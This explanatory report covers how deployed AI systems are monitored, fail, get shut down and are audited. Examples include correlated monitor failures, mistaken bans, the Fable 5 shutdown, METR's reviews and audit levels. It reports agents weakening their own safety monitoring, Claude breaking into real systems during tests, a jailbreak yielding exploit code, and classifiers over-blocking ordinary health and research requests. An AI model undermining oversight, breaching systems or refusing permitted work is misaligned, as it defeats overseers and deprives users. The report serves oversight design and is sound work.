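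The problem can be worse when a monitor runs on the same model as the system it watches, because it may make the same mistakes. Suppose the shop's refund agent makes 100 errors, and 60 of them come from confusing similar order numbers, as it did with 8841 and 8814. A monitor built on the same model may confuse them too. If it misses all 60 and 10% of the other 40, it misses 64 of the 100 errors, even though a general test would have measured a 10% miss rate. Text that tricks the agent might also trick the monitor when it reads the trace.

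These figures are invented, and the size of the shared part will vary between pairs of models. A company can estimate it by running the system and several candidate monitors on the same known failures and counting how often they fail together. A simple rule in ordinary code, such as refusing to pay anyone except the customer who asked, would catch the mistaken refund even if the models missed it.

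The system being monitored may even cause the monitor to fail. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### What to do when the monitor stops

If a monitor breaks while the AI system it watches still works, the operator can let the system run unwatched or stop it. Cloudflare reviewed this choice across its products after its outages. Where possible, a product now returns to the last settings that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". Otherwise, the product either carries on without the check ("fail open") or stops ("fail close"), depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Cloudflare chose "fail open" for the bot detector. Returning to old settings would have prevented most of the damage in November, but it can't help when the monitor's computers are down, and an old classifier won't recognise attacks discovered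 since.

Whether to stop an AI system when its monitor fails depends on what the system does. Suppose a hospital's assistant finds information in patients' records for the night staff, and the monitor that looks for wrong answers goes down for two hours. If the hospital stops the assistant, nurses have to search the records by hand, which is slower and could delay treatment. If the assistant keeps running, the hospital loses one check, but a nurse still reads each answer before acting on it. The hospital should probably keep it running and show a warning that the monitor is down.

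An agent that makes payments is different because nobody reads its decisions before the money is sent, and some payments can't be reversed. Stopping it for two hours mostly just delays some refunds. Yet letting it run seems better on average. If the agent makes 500 payments an hour of about $45 each and gets one in a thousand wrong, running it unmonitored for two hours would cost the shop about $45, which is hardly enough to justify delaying a thousand refunds.

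The average may not apply when the monitor is down, because someone who has learned to trick the agent may have disabled the monitor first. With a limit of $100 per payment, a thousand payments could then cost the shop up to $100,000. An operator therefore needs to consider the most damage the system could do unmonitored, as well as what it usually does.

Attackers can also exploit whichever rule the operator chooses. If the hospital always stops its assistant when the monitor fails, anyone who can crash the monitor can take the assistant away from the night staff. If the shop always lets its agent run, a thief can crash the monitor before stealing. Operators can limit both risks by setting a separate rule for each action. The hospital could let the assistant keep finding records but stop it from ordering medicines, and the shop could hold payments in a queue while the chatbot keeps answering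 questions.

### Mistaken bans

Central control failed on a small scale on 18 April 2026, when Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American financial technology company. In a notice quoted by NDTV, Anthropic told Belo that automated systems had detected signals of rule-breaking and that its staff had reviewed them "to validate our system's findings", but it did not name the violation. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that employees lost their conversation histories and the connections to their other tools until Anthropic restored the accounts, more than 15 hours after Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, complained publicly. Molina described the ban as an apparent false positive. If so, the reviewers repeated the software's mistake, perhaps because they saw only the signals that had caused it.

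Automated image checks at Discord, a chat platform with over 200 million monthly users, flagged harmless pictures such as chessboards and spreadsheets. The system should only have restricted uploads temporarily, but a bug made it ban the accounts instead and stopped it from restoring those that were cleared, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585*. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* reported in July 2026 that Discord's technology chief put the number of wrongly banned accounts at about 200 over grid-like images and 8,000 more since May over other images. Discord has reinstated them all. The bug affected only about one user in 24,000, which may be why it lasted so long.

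The total number of mistaken bans on AI services is hard to estimate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. If the same share of all bans were mistaken, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true figure is probably much lower, because wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal, and operators of throwaway accounts may just open new ones. But it is probably above 42,000, because some wrongly banned users will not have appealed.

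Classifiers can also restrict people without banning them. Fable 5 sends requests to a weaker model when a safety classifier flags them as risky, and at first it did this with many ordinary health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August reduced these diversions by about 85% in tests. Most of the earlier diversions were therefore unnecessary, unless the update also let many dangerous requests through.

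Users could complain about those diversions, but another Fable 5 safeguard restricted the development of advanced language models without notifying users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised in June and made the safeguard visible.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the largest recent case, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it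 switched both models off for everyone. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including some of OpenAI's, could do the same things. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check the claim. If it's right, the shutdown prevented little harm directly, since an attacker could have used another model.

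The order did lead to stronger safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. Much of the disruption fell on Fable 5's users. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, notes that businesses in Europe and Asia lost the model for the full period and had no recourse.

Such businesses can sign a contract with a second provider, as one executive quoted by McCann advises, but that provider may be only a partial substitute. Belo had access to Google's Gemini when Anthropic suspended its accounts, but Molina said that switching would have meant losing Belo's conversation histories and the processes built around Claude.

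### What one central monitor can and can't do

An organisation that sees everyone's traffic can find patterns that no customer could see alone, such as the same invented returns policy appearing in many shops or coordinated requests for search-engine keywords. It can also send out a defence as fast as Cloudflare sent out its faulty settings, which matters when attackers are already using a new technique. It is also clearer who is responsible than it was in the wiki case.

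Anyone who disables a central monitor, or learns to get past it, can do the same wherever it runs. A central store of full conversations is also more valuable to a thief. Central monitoring often lacks local knowledge too. A manager at Belo could have recognised the company's staff at once, and a person looking at the pictures Discord flagged would have seen a chessboard. Central control also gives one organisation power over people who can't easily leave. The Fable order added to this problem, because a government needed to command only one company to cut off users around the world.

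How much to centralise therefore depends on the task. Detection benefits most, because some patterns appear only in combined data. Collection benefits from a central copy, but other copies can be kept elsewhere. The case for central control is strongest for brief, narrow interventions, such as pausing one agent, and weakest for permanent bans and worldwide shutdowns, where a mistake does far more harm and there is usually more time to check.

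### Copies, separate monitors and staged updates

The easiest way to protect against lost records is for the shop to write each one to its own storage and delete it only after the central system confirms receipt. Microsoft could probably have resent its missing logs if all its machines had done this. If the shop kept its copies for longer, it could also compare the daily number of records in both places and notice a gap. But local copies give a thief a second place to steal conversations from, so the shop should keep them only briefly.

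Companies can reduce shared faults by using monitors that depend on different things. For example, they could combine a classifier from another developer, a fixed rule and a person who checks a random sample. As Belo found, people are not automatically independent, so a reviewer should see the original activity before seeing the software's verdict. Rao and colleagues list the right balance between automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

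CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both introduced staged updates, which go to a small group of machines first and to more only if nothing breaks. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when and where they receive these updates, so a hospital can wait until others have tried them.

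Releasing an update in stages delays protection for everyone who receives it later. It also exposes some customers to failures before others, and in one of Cloudflare's systems the non-paying customers go first. Staging works best for failures that are easy to see. If an AI provider tries out a new safety classifier that misses a dangerous kind of request, no machine crashes and the number of alerts falls, which may look like an improvement. The provider therefore has to send the classifier known dangerous examples at every stage and check that it still flags them.

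### Appeals and divided authority

In a good appeal, someone other than the original reviewer looks at the case, and the provider tells the user enough to answer the accusation. Anthropic's notice to Belo did not include enough information for that. A provider may have reason to withhold the exact signals, since a scammer could learn from them, but it could still name the rule and the time of the suspected breach. When a company has dozens of accounts, the provider could contact its administrator first, unless the danger is urgent.

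Providers can also make mistakes less harmful by restricting less of a user's account. In late November 2026 Google wrongly suspended software developer Noah Dunnagan's account, and he lost his email and photos along with Google's AI coding tool. Google blamed a system that looks for hijacked accounts, not his use of AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*, people who break the rules of a Google AI product normally get a warning and then lose only that product. Google is also letting more users recover suspended accounts by text message. Critics quoted in TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake* object that people shouldn't need contacts at Google or a viral post to get an account back.

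For larger decisions, a company can divide the authority to shut a system down. Any engineer on duty might be able to pause a single agent for an hour, while withdrawing a model from all customers would require two people from different teams to agree. This allows a quick response to a runaway agent and makes it harder for one mistaken or malicious employee to cut off every customer. The shutdown tools must not depend on the system that has failed. Cloudflare created backup ways into 18 important internal services and rehearsed using them with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

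Governments could divide their authority in a similar way. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe AI systems, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. A slow process would be dangerous if a model really were helping attackers, so the law could allow an immediate order that expires after a few days unless the government shows its evidence to a court or an independent technical body.

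The order did not apply to Americans, so a more selective shutdown would also have spared many of Fable 5's users. But to keep the model on for American users, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality already, which would have meant collecting more personal data from everyone.

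## Can outsiders audit an AI system after its release?

Most of the evidence on how well AI companies monitor their systems comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI ran its own replay of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's account of its nuclear classifier gives no error rate for real traffic. In a *post-deployment audit*, people independent of the provider examine an AI system already in use against stated criteria. How much auditors can establish depends largely on what the company lets them see.

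### What auditors can check with each kind of access

Auditors checking the kitchen-appliance shop's chatbot and the AI company behind it can ask the chatbot about returns as often as they like, as any customer can. One answer with an invented sixty-day limit would disprove the claim that the chatbot always gives the shop's real policy, but three hundred correct answers would not prove it, because real customers ask stranger questions and the shop could change the chatbot the next morning.

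A sample of the logs shows what real customers asked and what the chatbot told them. If the auditors draw 3,000 conversations at random and find none that gives a wrong return period, they can say with about 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a thousand contains that error. (If the true rate were one in a thousand, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of that size would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.) The calculation doesn't hold if the shop picks the conversations or has already deleted the ones that led to complaints.

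Auditors with full logs and internal documents can test claims about what the AI company does, for example that a person reviews every severe alert within an hour. They would compare the time of each alert with the time somebody first opened it, and check both against the written procedure and any incident reports the company sent to regulators. A single severe alert left unopened for more than an hour would disprove the claim. Auditors can't do these checks if the company didn't keep the records.

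Auditors who work inside the company can look for gaps in monitoring. They can ask an engineer why a monitor was off one afternoon, or ask each team whether it runs a copy of the model missing from the official list. This lets them test the claim that the company monitors every copy in use. Logs from the known copies cannot confirm that claim.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced developers, each requiring more access than the one before. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

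| Level | Time and cost | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed systems; practice that differs from the documents |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Faults in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment |
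| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | The company disclosed every training run above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed restrictions even if it tried to evade them | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that only the first level could be achieved immediately. They recommended it for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The fourth is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits, but the table clearly lists what the cheaper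 audits can't show.

### Why an audit of one product can mislead

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine a whole company, because a correct finding about one system can give a false picture of the rest. Anthropic, for example, has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in which these filters did not run on contractors' chats. Auditors who tested the public version of Claude during those months could have correctly reported that its filters worked, but to find the gap they would have had to ask who else was using the models.

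Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in security. A company may guard its public service well but its stored model weights poorly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the monitoring that the auditors approved.

### Data for governments

An audit examines one company, so it can't show how far a whole economy relies on one model. Stein and colleagues want governments to collect figures that would show this. Companies that host models would report their number of users, the volume of requests by industry and region, and the minutes of downtime per month. Application developers would report what people use their products for, such as therapy or screening CVs, and how often the products use tools such as a web browser. Governments would then link these figures to incidents and to wider data on jobs and incomes.

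Complaints about an AI system are more useful to a regulator who also has figures on how widely it is used. Ten complaints about a hiring tool are alarming if it screened 500 people but much less so if it screened five million, and a regulator with only the complaints can't tell which. If the figures also show that most of a country's large employers use the same model, the regulator knows to examine that model first.

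Statistical agencies already do something similar. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues see voluntary requests as quicker to arrange, but warn that the companies most willing to share may not be typical. They also acknowledge that competitors could use figures by industry to find gaps in the market, and that some of the data would be so coarse that an ordinary survey could replace it.

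Most of these figures are totals, so the government doesn't need to read anyone's messages. But somebody still has to sort conversations by purpose, which raises the same privacy problems as Clio and similar systems. Stein and Dunlop mention the narrower option of monitoring usage only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Both versions would help a government decide where to send auditors, but wouldn't show whether a particular company's monitors work.

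### Evaluators inside laboratories and the White House Accord

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing evaluators permanently inside AI companies, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to doing so. In November he outlined legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that would put evaluators inside every frontier laboratory. The legislation would also require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The law would matter more than the voluntary commitment because a company can withdraw access it granted by choice.

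The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies on 29 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as having agreed to independent evaluations. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House set deadlines on 3 December. The companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI, which it owns, are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

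The companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors can use that month to learn how a company works, but a contract signed in December can't list which of the January standards they will check. As Reuters describes it, the first deadline covers hiring an auditor, so a company could apparently meet it by hiring one with very little access.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

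The non-profit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. These reviews are narrower than a full audit, because METR critiques the evidence Anthropic presents instead of building its own case. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR agreed that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's next report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low.

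In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

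A conclusion that rests on a model's limited capabilities holds only until a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic released two in November. For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because they worked only from the internal report, they could judge whether its argument held together but not whether Anthropic's engineers had followed the procedures it described.

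Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for a separate review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. It added that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and estimated that they were improving on well-specified tests about twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

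METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Outside testers with deep access to OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents later found gaps in that monitoring, and OpenAI then extended its coverage.

Preparing for an outside audit can uncover a problem before the auditors start work. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling the complete records that METR, an outside auditor, had requested, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and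 found no others as severe.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City requires audits of some AI systems by law, and the results are discouraging. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use software to score or sort job applicants or candidates for promotion. If the software plays a large enough part in the decision, an independent auditor must have tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

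The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 30/40, or 0.75. The law requires employers to publish these ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer can comply while publishing a very low one.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for these summaries on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. This doesn't show that the other 373 broke the law, because outsiders can't tell an employer that is ignoring the law from one that is exempt. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs played too small a part to count, a decision the law leaves to the employer.

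The city's enforcement agency could have asked employers which software they used. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that agency, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. The agency had relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few applicants could have complained, because rejected applicants usually can't tell that software scored them, let alone that a required bias audit is missing.

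The law shows that a duty to publish achieves little if companies decide whether it applies to them and nobody checks, but it can't tell us whether the audits made hiring fairer where employers carried them out. Under the Accord, by contrast, everyone knows which six companies must hire an auditor, but somebody will still have to check what those auditors were allowed to examine.

### A prototype for ordinary organisations

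Most organisations that use AI are more like the shop or a New York employer than Anthropic, and they can't spend a million dollars on an audit. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure that a trained outsider could use in many settings. They call it assurance because it examines how people built and run a system as well as what the system does. They also want it to start before release and help the organisation improve, whereas they see audits as mostly retrospective and punitive.

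The procedure has four parts. A table sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first decision to use AI through to monitoring. A list of interview questions helps the assessor find out whether each person, including managers, developers, users and people affected by the system, did their part. A scoring guide describes good practice at each stage for the assessor to measure against. Finally, a report template includes recommendations. At the shop, the assessor might learn from the interviews, but not from a test of the chatbot alone, that the developers thought customer service was checking the chatbot's answers, while customer service thought the developers were.

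Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a tool that labels business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the procedure can be used in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

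The pilots are weak evidence. The researchers applied their own procedure, so the results don't show how well someone else would manage with the same documents. The researchers also assume that better processes lead to better systems, and they acknowledge that testing this would take long studies across many fields. A useful next step would be to have two teams assess the same system separately and compare their findings.

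### Who chooses and pays the auditors

Auditors who depend on the company they examine have a reason to be lenient. METR, an outside evaluator, avoids the most obvious form of this dependence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. But METR still needs their cooperation, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

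In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also points to its staff's close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR acknowledges. One co-author of METR's November report on Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. METR disclosed this and has changed its rules to require anyone in that position to step aside.

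The best evidence that METR isn't captive is that it twice told the public that Anthropic's reasoning was inadequate, which a captive auditor would be unlikely to do. But although METR can criticise a company in public, it has no authority to order the company to fix a monitor or keep a model off the market. Banks take a supervisor's findings seriously because a regulator can act on them.

Staffing is also a problem. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had laptops, offices and internal access at Anthropic similar to those of the company's own risk teams. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents.

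Brundage and colleagues suggest several remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it had examined. Standard terms would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and from the third level upwards someone other than the company would have to pay. Another body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as an American regulator does with the accountants of listed companies. New York's experience suggests that this body would need to look for missing and superficial audits itself rather than wait for complaints.

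### Trade secrets and the right to publish

Details of how a company trains its models help auditors judge the risks, but they would also help its competitors. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions in METR's November report make its work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what speeds up AI research would help others go faster and so increase the danger. The argument is reasonable, but it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't judge the redactions without seeing what was removed.

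Anthropic's newer terms for METR deal with part of this. The company can't veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for example, needs approval before it publishes. That falls short of Anthropic's own conditions for outside evaluators, which include freedom to publish their observations without prior restrictions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026).

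In other industries, people accept an auditor's opinion without seeing all the evidence because they know which rules the auditor applied. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that AI is ready for such audits. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in her own name, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. If she is right, readers need the evidence as well as the auditor's opinion. Her objection applies less to simpler claims, such as that a person reviews every severe alert within an hour, and the first audits could concentrate on those. For secrets that would be dangerous to reveal, Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

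### Questions that travel to the data

METR's six employees at Anthropic can't see customer data. That protects privacy, but it presumably also keeps them from checking for themselves how often Claude fails in customers' conversations. One way around this is for auditors to write a program and test it on invented records with the same format as the real ones. The company checks that the program won't copy out private text, runs it on its own machines, and gives the auditors only the answer, for instance that 14 of October's 2,310 severe alerts waited more than an hour.

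Secure hardware can let auditors test a model without the company handing it over or the auditors revealing their test questions, which the company could otherwise train the model to answer. The open-source project OpenMined has tried its software for this, PySyft, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues note that the trial used only small systems that were not in real use, so it shows that the method can work but not that it could handle a large provider's traffic.

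The method also can't detect records that the company left out. If staff had deleted 200 late alerts, the program would still return 14. A hash chain could expose the deletion, but it wouldn't show that records were never made because a monitor was switched off. Because auditors don't read the alerts themselves, they also lose the chance to notice something they weren't looking for. They could reduce this loss by reading a small random sample on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, but that would reveal information about the people in the sample.

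### Systems that change after the audit

An audit describes a system as it was on certain dates. Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company may update the model, connect a new tool or relax a filter. They want auditors to list the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when one of them changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as who may stop a release, once or twice a year. They would do a fresh review after a new model or a serious incident, and software would monitor the settings continuously. Auditors could also check automatically that customers get the model they tested.

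For the shop's chatbot, a finding might apply only to model version 5.1 with instructions version 14. If the shop rewrites the instructions every Monday and a new audit takes three weeks, the shop will almost never have a valid audit. The auditors must therefore decide in advance which changes matter. The finding could still apply after a change to the greeting, while a new return period could require an automatic test of a few hundred questions, and permission to pay refunds above $100 could require a full review.
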